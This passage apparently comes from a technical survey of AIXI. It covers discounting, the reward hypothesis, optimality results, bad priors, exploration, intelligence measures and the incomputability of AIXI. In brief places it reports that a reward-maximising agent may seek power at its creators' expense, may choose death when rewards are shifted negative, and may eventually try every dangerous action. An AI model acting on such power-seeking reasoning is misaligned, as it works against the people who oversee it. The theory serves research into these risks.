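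Geometric discounting, with the same γ at every step, is the only scheme that treats all ages alike and is time-consistent, meaning that it never leads an agent to abandon its own plan. Its drawback is that the agent's horizon never grows. When γ is 0.99, half of the total weight on future rewards lies within the next 69 steps, whether the agent is new or a million steps old. Hutter's slides also consider giving the reward at step k the weight 1/(k(k + 1)). Half the remaining weight at step k then lies within the next k steps, so an agent that has lived 1,000 steps looks about 1,000 steps ahead. This scheme is also time-consistent, because a reward's weight depends only on the step at which it arrives. As its horizon grows, the agent can eventually justify tests that a fixed horizon would always rule out. Hutter finds the scheme plausible because people seldom plan much further ahead than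 they have already lived.

### What a reward can express

AIXI's goal is supplied from outside, so it depends on the reward hypothesis, the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", in Richard Sutton's wording, amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Majeed defended this claim, while *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) determined exactly which goals satisfy it.

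They treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had shown that expected utility can represent a ranking if and only if it meets four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: the ranking has no cycles.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when a lottery mixes each of them, at the same odds, with a third option.
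- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Under these conditions, each history has a utility, and a designer can set the reward at each step to the change in utility, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. This is enough for general reinforcement learning, where a reward may depend on the whole history, although whoever assigns the rewards may have to remember all of it.

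A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth condition. Adding the same first step to two futures may weaken the preference between them, but only by a factor γ that depends on the step and not on the futures. Bowling and colleagues proved that the five conditions together are necessary and sufficient, and checked the theorem by computer in the proof language Lean. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that even when preferences have the Markov property, a plain sum of rewards may not capture them, and the agent may need a second signal that multiplies later rewards.

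The conditions exclude some goals that people have. The owner of a household robot might refuse to accept any risk to a child, however small, in return for a cleaner house. No lottery between a clean house and an injured child would then be exactly as good as a slightly dirty house, so this ranking violates continuity. Other people may be unable to rank justice against mercy, which violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) highlights both kinds of case and recommends being open to other ways of describing goals. AIXI has the same limits because it compares policies by a single expected value.

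### Goals other than reward

Even when rewards can express a goal, AIXI receives only the reward signal and maximises that. Wyeth and Hutter note the argument that AIXI would seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards its creators chose to give. They therefore replace the sum of rewards with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each entire history, so percepts need not contain a reward. A designer can then specify the goal directly, but a utility that depends on observations can still favour an agent that arranges to receive high-utility observations.

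Earlier researchers had proposed special cases. Laurent Orseau introduced knowledge-seeking agents, which gain utility from learning and are implemented in *AIXIjs*. For one of them, the utility of a percept is how much it reduces the entropy, or uncertainty, of the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. This agent would try R in the example above no matter how little time it had left.

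Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function, meaning one for which a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Discounted reward is continuous because rewards after step n can add at most γⁿ/(1 − γ). Without discounting, the utility in the button example is not continuous, because after a billion steps without a press it could still end up as 0 or almost 1.

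To calculate an expected utility over entire histories, the agent also needs some way to value missing probability, an issue that was hidden when utility was a sum of rewards. AIXI's mixture, like Solomonoff's, includes programs that stop producing output, so the probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts can sum to less than one.

### Missing probability as death

An agent that receives no further percept never acts again, so in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step. They proved that AIXI behaves exactly as if death were a state with reward 0 forever. This 0 comes from a sum over percepts that has no term for the case in which none arrives, rather than from a designer's choice.

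Adding a constant to every reward, which is harmless in ordinary reinforcement learning, can therefore change what the agent does. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can either carry on at 0.5 per step, which is worth 5, or take an action that certainly kills it, which is worth 0. The agent carries on. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes carrying on worth −5 but leaves death at 0, so the agent chooses death. Without missing probability, the subtraction would lower the value of every policy by 10 and leave the choice unchanged. Martin and colleagues proved more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are never negative and seeks it when they are always negative.

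They also found that the longer AIXI lives, the safer it believes itself to be. Suppose it starts with equal weights on a safe world and on one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. If it survives 20 steps, the weight of the deadly world drops to about 0.11, because the chance of surviving that long there is only 0.9^20, or about 0.12. This happens even if the deadly world is the real one, though few agents would then live long enough to become so confident. AIXI may still expect to die from actions it has never tried.

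### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches any real chance of death. On the alternative reading, a program that stops producing output has simply stopped making predictions, and the agent doesn't know what comes next. The agent's beliefs are then the set of all probability distributions that keep the probabilities the mixture assigns and divide the missing part among the possible continuations in any way.

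The Choquet integral turns such beliefs into one number by, in effect, giving all the missing probability to the worst continuation. In the toy example for Solomonoff's predictor, the programs left after 0101 gave probability 8/15 to a 0 and 3/15 to a 1, and 4/15 was missing. If a 0 is worth 10 and a 1 is worth 4, the Choquet integral counts the missing 4/15 as a 1 and gives (8/15) × 10 + (7/15) × 4 = 7.2. If the missing probability instead means death, with a utility of 0, the result is about 6.1.

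The two readings give the same value for ordinary AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of discounted reward equals the standard value when rewards are never negative and 0 is always possible. They are equal because the worst that can follow a silence is then a reward of 0 forever, as in the death state.

When 0 is not a possible reward, the readings can lead to opposite choices. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If an ending is death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. On the pessimistic reading of ignorance, each missing reward counts as at least 1, the lowest possible reward here. This adds 2/3 to the value of action 2, which makes it the better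 choice at 4/3.

The ignorance reading removes the odd effect of shifting rewards. Each distribution in the set adds up to 1, so subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every policy's worst case by the same amount.

It also makes values easier to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter show that if an algorithm can approximate a continuous utility and the mixture from below, it can do the same for the Choquet value and for the highest Choquet value over all policies. This can fail under the death reading when rewards are negative, because each newly found program that continues the history to a negative reward lowers the estimate. The death reading is more flexible, however. It lets a designer assign higher utility to a history that ends than to its worst continuation, which no Choquet integral can represent. A designer might want this for an agent that should finish a job and stop.

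Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a well-founded way to normalise the probabilities instead. Solomonoff's normalisation would give the toy example a value of about 8.4 rather than 7.2. However, it leaves out the silent programs, and nobody has given a convincing reason to prefer it.

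## What is proved about AIXI, and how a bad prior undoes it

AIXI tries an unfamiliar action only when its prior and horizon make the test worth the expected loss. Whether it tests enough to end up acting well depends on which of several proposed standards is used. In the table, values are scaled from 0 to 1 to make the standards easier to compare. The gap is the optimal value in the true environment minus the policy's value there, at the history the agent has reached.

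| Property | What a policy must do | Does AIXI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimality | Reach the highest average value over all environments, weighted by the prior | Yes, by definition |
| Pareto optimality | Leave no other policy that does at least as well in every environment and better in one | Yes |
| Self-optimisation | Close the gap in every environment of a class, on every history | Not for all computable environments |
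| Strong asymptotic optimality | Close the gap with probability one, on the histories it produces itself | No |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | Bring the expected gap to zero | No |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | Bring the average gap over all steps so far to zero, with probability one | No |

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. In the same paper he proved the self-optimising theorem, which Lattimore and Hutter (2011) restate in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*: if some policy is self-optimising in a class of environments, then so is the Bayesian agent whose mixture covers that class. The theorem holds for finite MDPs in which the agent can always get back to every state, provided that its horizon keeps growing. Leike explains that exploring such an MDP from scratch takes a fixed number of steps, which become a negligible share of a growing horizon. With a constant γ the share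 never shrinks, and the guarantee fails. The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because its mixture covers all computable environments and no policy is self-optimising in that class.

AIXI has one guarantee about learning in every computable environment. Its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value along the history it produces, because its predictions converge along that history.

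### Worlds with traps

No agent can succeed in every computable world, whatever its prior. Hutter's standard example has two worlds and two doors. In the first world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the right door to 0 forever. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before it chooses, and it can never go back.

An agent's regret is the total reward it loses by not following the best policy for its world. An agent that goes left has no regret in the first world and a regret of m after m steps in the second. An agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of m/2 in both. Learning theorists usually want regret to grow more slowly than m, so that the average regret per step approaches zero, but no policy can achieve this in both worlds.

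The asymptotic standards avoid this problem, rather unsatisfyingly, by comparing the agent with the best continuation of the history it has actually reached. Once the agent has gone through the wrong door, every action is worth 0, so every action is optimal and the gap is zero. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent could walk into an inescapable "hell" and still count as optimal, and they see no way around this for learning in worlds with traps.

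### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was at least weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 with an argument that works for every prior giving each computable environment positive weight.

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 every time, while a risky action starts an excursion that gives no reward for so long that later rewards hardly count. If AIXI kept making such excursions forever, its true value at the start of each one would approach 0. By the guarantee about learning, its own estimate of that value would also approach 0. But this world is deterministic and AIXI never sees evidence against it, so the weight AIXI gives it never falls below its starting weight w. Since the safe action is worth 1/2 in this world, AIXI's estimate of the best available value stays at w/2 or more. This is a contradiction, so AIXI must eventually stop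 making excursions.

A second world is identical until after that last excursion, when the risky action starts to give a reward of 1 every time. AIXI never finds out, so the gap stays at 1/2 forever. Orseau called this the "good enough" effect, because the agent eventually decides that further tests aren't worth the reward it expects to lose by running them.

### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's agent explores for a while and then stops. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed priors under which AIXI may never explore.

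The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π. The environment ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from π. A new mixture weights ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, for some small ε. This mixture still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it is also universal, and some universal machine produces it.

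As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign every percept the same probability, so evidence never changes their relative weights, and ξ keeps a weight of ε/(1 + ε). A departure from π has value only under ξ, so its value in the mixture is at most ε/(1 + ε), however high it would be under ξ alone. Following π has the same value in the mixture as under ξ, so AIXI follows π as long as that value stays above ε.

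Suppose π is a factory routine that yields a reward of 0.1 per step, a lever next to the machine would yield 1 per step, and ε is 0.05. Once AIXI has learned the routine's reward, staying with the routine is worth 0.1, while pulling the lever seems to be worth at most 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. A single pull would refute ν, but AIXI never pulls the lever, so after a million steps the odds in favour of disaster are still 20 to 1.

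Leike and Hutter give a similar example in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and π gets every third bit right. AIXI then scores 1/3, less than it would by guessing. It avoids this if it maximizes only the next reward, because it loses nothing by deviating from π on the steps where π predicts wrongly.

A slight change of machine can cause this. Leike and Hutter calculate that the machine behind the dogmatic prior can run the original machine's programs with an interpreter of −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, which is 5 bits for the factory. Those 5 extra bits add less than 2 to the bound on the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor, but the same change makes the agent in the factory lose nine tenths of the reward. The invariance theorem, which limits how much a change of machine can affect a predictor, has no counterpart for AIXI.

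A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with two actions and a lifetime of m steps. The machine reads m random bits before it runs a program, and it flips the agent's action at each step where the bit is 1. The world then receives a random sequence of actions whatever the agent does, so all policies have the same value and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This machine is more obviously contrived, since all its programs are longer than m bits, and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime is extended.

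### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality does not depend on the prior, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. The property therefore cannot show that AIXI is better than any other policy.

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. No policy dominates any other. If policy B does better than policy A in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history step by step, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. A program for this environment needs only the finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if A is not. A does better than B there, so B does not dominate A. This holds even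 if A is a policy that does nothing.

Pareto optimality is more informative for pure prediction than for agents. Hutter showed in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that, under some measures of error, no other predictor does at least as well as the mixture on every source. The argument that weakens the property for agents uses an environment that rewards an arbitrary action, and it doesn't carry over to prediction because a source of data can't react to a forecast.

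### What is left of the claim to be the best agent

In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Ten years later, he and Leike concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine, though it might still serve as a gold standard for AI. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, explain that AIXI is still optimal in a narrower sense. No agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, though other agents can get more reward in some environments. This result shows how an agent with that prior should act, but gives no reason to adopt the prior.

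Leike and Hutter call the bad machines unnatural, and they do not prove that a machine based on an ordinary programming language would make AIXI dogmatic. AIXI could therefore be defended by ruling out unnatural machines, but "natural" is hard to define. Requiring short interpreters to and from a reference machine does not exclude the dogmatic machine, which is easy to describe when π and ε are simple, so both interpreters can be fairly short. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the partial answer that a class of machines with desirable properties for induction must not assign arbitrary weights to universal machines or to universal mixtures. Whether such a class exists is still open.

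The same paper points out that Solomonoff's error bounds allow terrible decisions, since the bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how large the constants become for predictors trained to imitate the universal mixture. If two machines have interpreters of at most c bits for each other, the weight of a source can change by a factor of up to 4^c, or about a million when c is 10. Even with a bad prior, a predictor keeps receiving the data that correct it.

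### Limits on agents without randomness

The obvious repair for a prior that can keep an agent from exploring is to make the agent explore regardless. Lattimore and Hutter proved three limits on what this can achieve in deterministic computable environments.

No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if an algorithm can compute the discount weights. Suppose "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop taking "down" for long stretches, since each stretch would open a gap between its value and the optimal value. When γ is 0.99, a quarter of the weight on future rewards falls in the next 29 steps, so after some step T the policy never takes "down" 29 times in a row. Now suppose a second environment is identical except that, after T, the 29th "down" in a row and every further one pays 1. Going down is then worth about 0.75, but the policy never discovers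 this and gets at most 0.5.

The second limit is that no computable policy is even weakly optimal, because a computable environment can simulate the policy and give a reward of 1 only for actions the policy does not take.

The third concerns agents whose horizon grows in proportion to their age, as it does when the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the scheme Hutter finds plausible. To discover what a patient agent could gain, such an agent has to explore at step t for about t more steps. By then it has spent about half its life exploring, so no policy, even an incomputable one, can bring the average gap to zero.

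Leike stresses that these limits hold only for deterministic policies. The first and third proofs place a hidden reward after the policy's last long exploration. A stochastic policy need not have a last exploration. Its value also averages over its own future random choices, so a small chance of exploring lowers that value only slightly.

### Agents that keep exploring

Lattimore and Hutter's own agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. To explore, it starts a burst of random actions at step t with probability 1/t, and the burst lasts log t steps. These bursts take up only about 95 of the first million steps. With a constant γ, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability one.

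The drawback is an extremely long wait. In the example above, the agent may need to take "down" 29 times in a row by chance, if its current model gives it no reason to try. Bursts become long enough for this only at about step 4 × 10^12, and even then the chance of success is one in 2^29, or about one in 540 million. Later bursts are longer, so each has more chances to succeed, but they are also rarer, and the typical waiting time is a number with roughly 20,000 digits.

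Some knowledge-seeking agents choose actions to maximise expected information about which environment they are in. They eventually learn to predict the results even of actions they do not take, which AIXI is not guaranteed to do. A variant that seeks unpredictable percepts instead does badly in noisy worlds, where it can keep observing random noise forever. Both kinds of agent ignore reward. One could let a knowledge-seeking agent explore first and then switch to AIXI, but the agent can't tell when it has learned enough, because checking would require knowing the true environment.

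BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, instead switches between experimenting and acting as AIXI would. At each decision it calculates how much information the best experiment within its horizon would yield. If the amount exceeds a threshold, which falls slowly towards zero, it carries out the experiment for a full horizon. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in noisy computable worlds too, provided that its horizon grows more slowly than the number of steps it has taken. Leike and Hutter object that it has to perform experiments even when it calculates that they are very likely to lose a great deal of reward or be extremely dangerous.

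Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between treatments, needs no separate measure of information. The agent draws one environment from its current posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a full horizon, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that this brings the expected gap to zero in every environment of the class, with no condition on the discounting.

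Leike explains the intuition through three kinds of environment that the agent may draw. For some, the optimal policy is also nearly optimal in the real world, so drawing them does no harm. Others predict more reward than the real world gives, so following their optimal policies yields less than predicted and lowers their weight. The rest predict too little reward. Following their optimal policies may never reveal the error, but the agent also draws good environments from time to time, and the higher rewards it then receives count against the pessimistic ones. In the factory, about one draw in 21 is an environment other than the dogmatic ν, so the agent eventually draws one whose optimal policy uses the lever.

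Thompson sampling can waste a lot of reward while learning. Leike describes a row of slot machines in which the first pays 1 − ε, one of n others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With n = 100, ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, a Bayesian agent stays with the first machine and gives up a total reward of 0.1. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines before it finds the best one and gives up about 50.

It is also not strongly optimal, because it commits to each draw for a full horizon. Leike constructs a world in which it repeatedly starts a two-step detour. After the first step it would do better to turn back, but it carries on, and with γ = 0.9 the gap at that moment is at least 0.045. This happens infinitely often, though with a probability that shrinks towards zero.

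In 2015 Leike and Hutter still listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, found a randomising agent, Inq, that achieves it in all computable probabilistic environments if its horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn about which environment it is in. They compared a simplified version with agents that have only the weak guarantee, in small grid worlds.

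### The danger of trying everything

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still names Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI's bad priors, but in a world with traps it may do more harm than the bad prior. Cohen and his co-authors proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that an asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything. Unless the real world already offers nearly the highest possible reward, the agent will, with probability one, follow any given computable policy for any given number of steps, infinitely often, in any recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

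The reason is that some computable world behaves exactly like the real one until the agent has carried out the policy a thousand times, and then gives the highest reward forever. An agent that stopped at 999 would miss that reward, and there is a similar world for every other number of repetitions. If one of the policies is to jump off a cliff, the agent will jump. Only the fact that the situation never recurs keeps it from jumping infinitely often.

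Safer guarantees require an assumption about the environment. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that has behaved as badly as possible up to step t can still regain nearly all the optimal value by acting well from then on, with the loss vanishing as t grows. In a recoverable environment, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps, provided that the discount weights stay positive and never increase, and that the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Thompson sampling therefore has low regret per step under these conditions. Recoverability is a very demanding assumption when the discount factor γ is constant, because the agent's horizon stays the same and recovery has to become faster as the agent ages.

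Even then, the guarantees concern only the limit, so the agent can behave arbitrarily badly for any finite time. Leike would prefer a bound on how long learning takes, but no such bound is possible for all computable environments without further assumptions. The choice is between an agent that may never test its prior and one that will eventually try every danger, and neither is desirable where a mistake can be irreversible.

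### Measuring intelligence by the same average

Shane Legg and Hutter turned AIXI's objective into a definition of intelligence in 2007. After collecting dozens of informal definitions, they summarised them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) V_ν(π)

where V_ν(π) is the value of policy π in environment ν from the first step on. This is the policy's value under the universal mixture, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. It also means that the score depends on the machine.

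Leike and Hutter define an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. On a machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores almost as high as possible on some machine. The weights therefore determine how agents rank, whereas in prediction they affect only the size of an error bound.

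With discounting, the measure also depends almost entirely on early success. When γ is 0.99, an agent that memorised AIXI's responses for the first 459 steps and then did nothing would score within 0.01 of AIXI. The table of responses would be impossibly large, but the agent would not have to learn anything. Legg and Hutter's original version of the measure has no explicit discounting.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) defends the measure because it applies equally to humans and machines and captures what matters for control, since the higher-scoring of two agents with conflicting goals in a shared environment will typically win. That is plausible when the weights favour environments like the shared one, but an arbitrary universal Turing machine does not ensure that they do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights themselves and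 rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify them.

François Chollet's rival definition, based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, has a similar weakness. According to *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one of the definition's central quantities can change by far more than an additive constant when the universal language changes. The paper also mentions the practical solution of fixing one language with as little built-in information as possible. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had already built a prototype test of the Legg-Hutter kind and used it to compare several artificial agents.

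Genewein and colleagues use the score to put human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuum, but they say this use is "not literal". Their working definitions compare AI with people instead. Human-level AI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The score supports the idea that intelligence comes in degrees and that breadth counts, and most of the objections don't undermine this modest use.

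They also caution that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its counterpart in today's language models is the architecture together with the training method. A fair comparison with a trained model would first give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised algorithm may do better on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it only as the set widens towards all computable tasks, weighted according to the chosen machine.

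Genewein and colleagues accept that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for systems meant to be useful in this one, and that the choice of machine may matter in practice. But restricting the tasks to those of human interest would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. They suggest instead collecting as much data as possible from sources people care about and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. The data would then largely determine the prior, but could correct a dogmatic prior only if it included records of what happened when someone departed from the policy.

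## Why AIXI cannot be computed

No algorithm can compute AIXI's choices, however long it runs, so faster hardware cannot make AIXI practical. Algorithms do exist for weaker versions of the agent. Faster hardware would speed these up, but they need far more computation than any physical machine could supply.

### From the halting problem to the universal prior

Some programs stop and others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine which will happen for every program. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

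An algorithm for the universal prior M would solve this halting problem. A specially built universal machine, simplified from one in Leike's thesis, makes the link easy to see. Number all the programs for an ordinary universal machine U, starting from 0. The new machine follows three rules:

- If the input starts with 00, it runs the rest of the input on U.
- If the input starts with 01, it does the same but swaps every 0 and 1 in the output.
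- If the input is n + 1 ones followed by a zero, it runs program number n. If that program stops, the machine prints n + 1 ones followed by a zero.

For n = 3, the first two rules contribute equally to M(11110) and M(00001), because the strings are mirror images of each other. The third rule adds 2^(−5), or 1/32, to M(11110) if program 3 stops, and never adds anything to M(00001). An algorithm that computed both values to within 1/200 would therefore reveal whether program 3 stops. The same argument works for every n, though larger n requires greater precision, so no algorithm computes M on this machine.

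Putnam's argument extends the result to every universal machine. If M were computable, there would be a computable sequence whose first n bits M gives a probability of at most 2^(−n), for every n. But by dominance, that probability must be at least the weight of the program that prints the sequence, which is a fixed positive number. If the program has 100 bits, the two bounds contradict each other at the 101st bit.

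Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI isn't computable, whichever universal machine is used to define it. If it were, some computable world would give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever after the first departure. AIXI's estimate of its own value converges to the true value, so in this world it would approach 0. But AIXI would always value departing from its policy at no less than w, the weight it initially gives to this world, because every percept is consistent with this world and so never lowers that weight. AIXI would eventually have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

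### Estimates that converge without a deadline

Although M is incomputable, it is lower semicomputable. An algorithm can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−l(p)) to its estimate of M(x) each time a program p finishes printing x. The estimate never decreases and converges to M(x). But the algorithm can't determine how close its current estimate is to M(x), because a program that has not yet printed x may still do so.

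A prediction is a ratio, so its estimate can fall as well as rise while the programs run. In the toy example with programs B to E, suppose B, C and D have already printed 0101 and their next bit, while the slower program E is still working. The estimated probability of a 1 is 3/11, or 0.27. When E prints 0101, the estimate drops to 3/15, or 0.20. If E then printed a 1, the estimate would rise to 7/15, or 0.47. E prints nothing more, so 0.20 is correct, but an observer who only watched the programs run could not be sure of that.

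A function is limit computable if an algorithm can produce estimates that converge to its value. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) contrasts these functions, which can be approximated to a precision that is "arbitrary but unknown", with estimable functions, which an algorithm can approximate to any precision chosen in advance. The halting problem is limit computable because an algorithm can guess that a program runs forever and change the guess if the program stops. The guess for each program changes at most once, but this method never confirms that a program runs forever.

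### Counting quantifiers

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks questions by how far they are from being computable. A question's level depends on how many times "there is" and "for all" alternate in front of a check that a computer can complete.

"Program n stops" means that there is a k such that n stops within k steps, and this single "there is" puts the statement in the class Σ₁. "Program n runs forever" is in Π₁ because it starts with "for all" instead. "Program n prints infinitely many bits" means that for every m there is a k such that n has printed m bits by step k. These two quantifiers put it in Π₂, and its negation is in Σ₂. Each further alternation between "for all" and "there is" raises the subscript by one.

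The class Δₙ contains the questions that have both a Σₙ and a Πₙ form. The Δ₁ questions are exactly those an algorithm can answer. The Δ₂ questions are the limit computable ones, which an algorithm can approach through an endless series of improving guesses. Above Δ₂, this method fails without an oracle, an imaginary device that answers halting questions. Leike and Hutter therefore argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable to be useful as a guide to practical work.

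The level of a numerical function f is the level of the question "is f(x) greater than q?", where q is any fraction. The level of a policy is the level of the question "does the policy take action a after history h?" The table gives the levels for agents that act forever and discount future rewards. "Within ε" means that the policy's value is always less than ε below the best possible value.

| Function or policy | Level at most | Proved lower limit |
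|---|---|---|
| M(x) | Σ₁ | Not Δ₁ |
| Predictions M(xb)/M(x) | Δ₂ | Neither Σ₁ nor Π₁ |
| AIXI, exact | Δ₃ | As hard as any Σ₁ question |
| AIXI, within ε | Δ₂ | As hard as any Σ₁ question |
| AIXI with iterative value, exact | Δ₄ | As hard as any Π₂ question |
| AIXI with iterative value, within ε | Δ₃ | As hard as any Π₂ question |

The levels for M come from a companion paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). Solomonoff's normalised prior is harder to compute than M for whole strings (Δ₂ instead of Σ₁), but its predictions are on the same level as M's. The lower bounds for AIXI, like the example above, hold for specially built universal machines.

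### Why exact choices are harder than good ones

When two actions are tied, the agent can take either, but finding out whether they are tied can be very hard. Suppose action L gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Action R gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 + 2^(−k−1) if a certain program halts at step k, and with probability 0.5 if the program never halts. Only the next reward counts, and the agent takes L in a tie. The exactly optimal agent then takes R if and only if the program halts, so it has to solve the halting problem.

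An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.001 can avoid this problem by running the program for ten steps. If the program stops in that time, the agent takes R. Otherwise R is better by less than 0.0003, so the agent can take either action. This is why an agent that knows a computable world can compute a policy within ε of the best, while an exactly optimal policy is in general only limit computable.

AIXI's values are only limit computable, which moves both results up one level of the arithmetical hierarchy. An algorithm that always favours the action with the higher current estimate may switch back and forth forever when the true values are equal. One that switches only when the other action leads by a fixed margin eventually settles on a good action. Small losses accumulate over successive steps, but with a discount factor γ, a loss of δ at every step adds up to at most δ/(1 − γ). When γ is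 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 per step keeps the whole policy within 0.1 of the best. Leike and Hutter point out that ε can also shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so accepting an ε-optimal policy sacrifices little value.

Before this work, Hutter had written that an algorithm exists whose outputs eventually converge to AIXI's exact action. Because of the problem with ties, his argument works only when one action is strictly best.

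Tolerating small losses doesn't make AIXI computable. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine that gives a large weight to a world where the agent must choose between two actions after a signal that encodes a number n. One action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if program n halts, and otherwise the world produces no more percepts. The values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even an agent that tolerates a loss of 1/9 has to choose correctly, and doing so would solve the halting problem.

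### Rewards in worlds that may end

The last two rows of the table use the definition of value in Hutter's 2005 book. This iterative definition totals the rewards over m steps, counting only histories that last all m steps, and then takes the limit as m grows. In the limit, rewards count only if percepts never stop. Leike and Hutter prefer a recursive definition, which counts each reward when the agent receives it. The two definitions agree unless the mixture gives some probability to percepts stopping, as AIXI's mixture always does.

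The iterative definition can favour a plainly worse action. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends, and another gives a reward of 0.01, after which the world continues forever without further rewards. The iterative value of the first action is 0, so the agent takes the second, whereas an agent with recursive values takes the first.

The recursive and iterative values also differ in how hard they are to approximate. If no rewards are negative, looking further ahead never lowers the estimate of the recursive value. It can lower the estimate of the iterative value, because a history may end at a later step, which removes the rewards already counted for it. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 each time a certain program prints another bit, and the environment stops producing percepts if the program stops printing. The action's iterative value is positive only if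 the program prints forever, which is a Π₂ question. No limit computable agent can answer every question of this kind, even if small losses in value are allowed.

The abstract of *On the Computability of AIXI* states without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable, but the paper proves this only for the iterative definition, and only on some machines. With recursive values, the paper proves that ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable. It leaves open whether exact AIXI is too, showing only that computing it is at least as hard as the halting problem.

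The companion paper similarly shows that a modified version of BayesExp, the agent that experiments when it expects to learn enough, is limit computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal. Reflective oracles, which let agents reason about other agents as powerful as themselves, can also be limit computable.

Genewein and colleagues mention algorithms that approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. However, such an algorithm cannot compute how far it still is from AIXI, and no computable function bounds how long it may need.

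### AIXItl: choosing among programs with proofs

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a computable agent with fixed resource limits, and described the idea in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The letters t and l in the name refer to the limits, which are t steps of computing time per action and programs of at most l bits.

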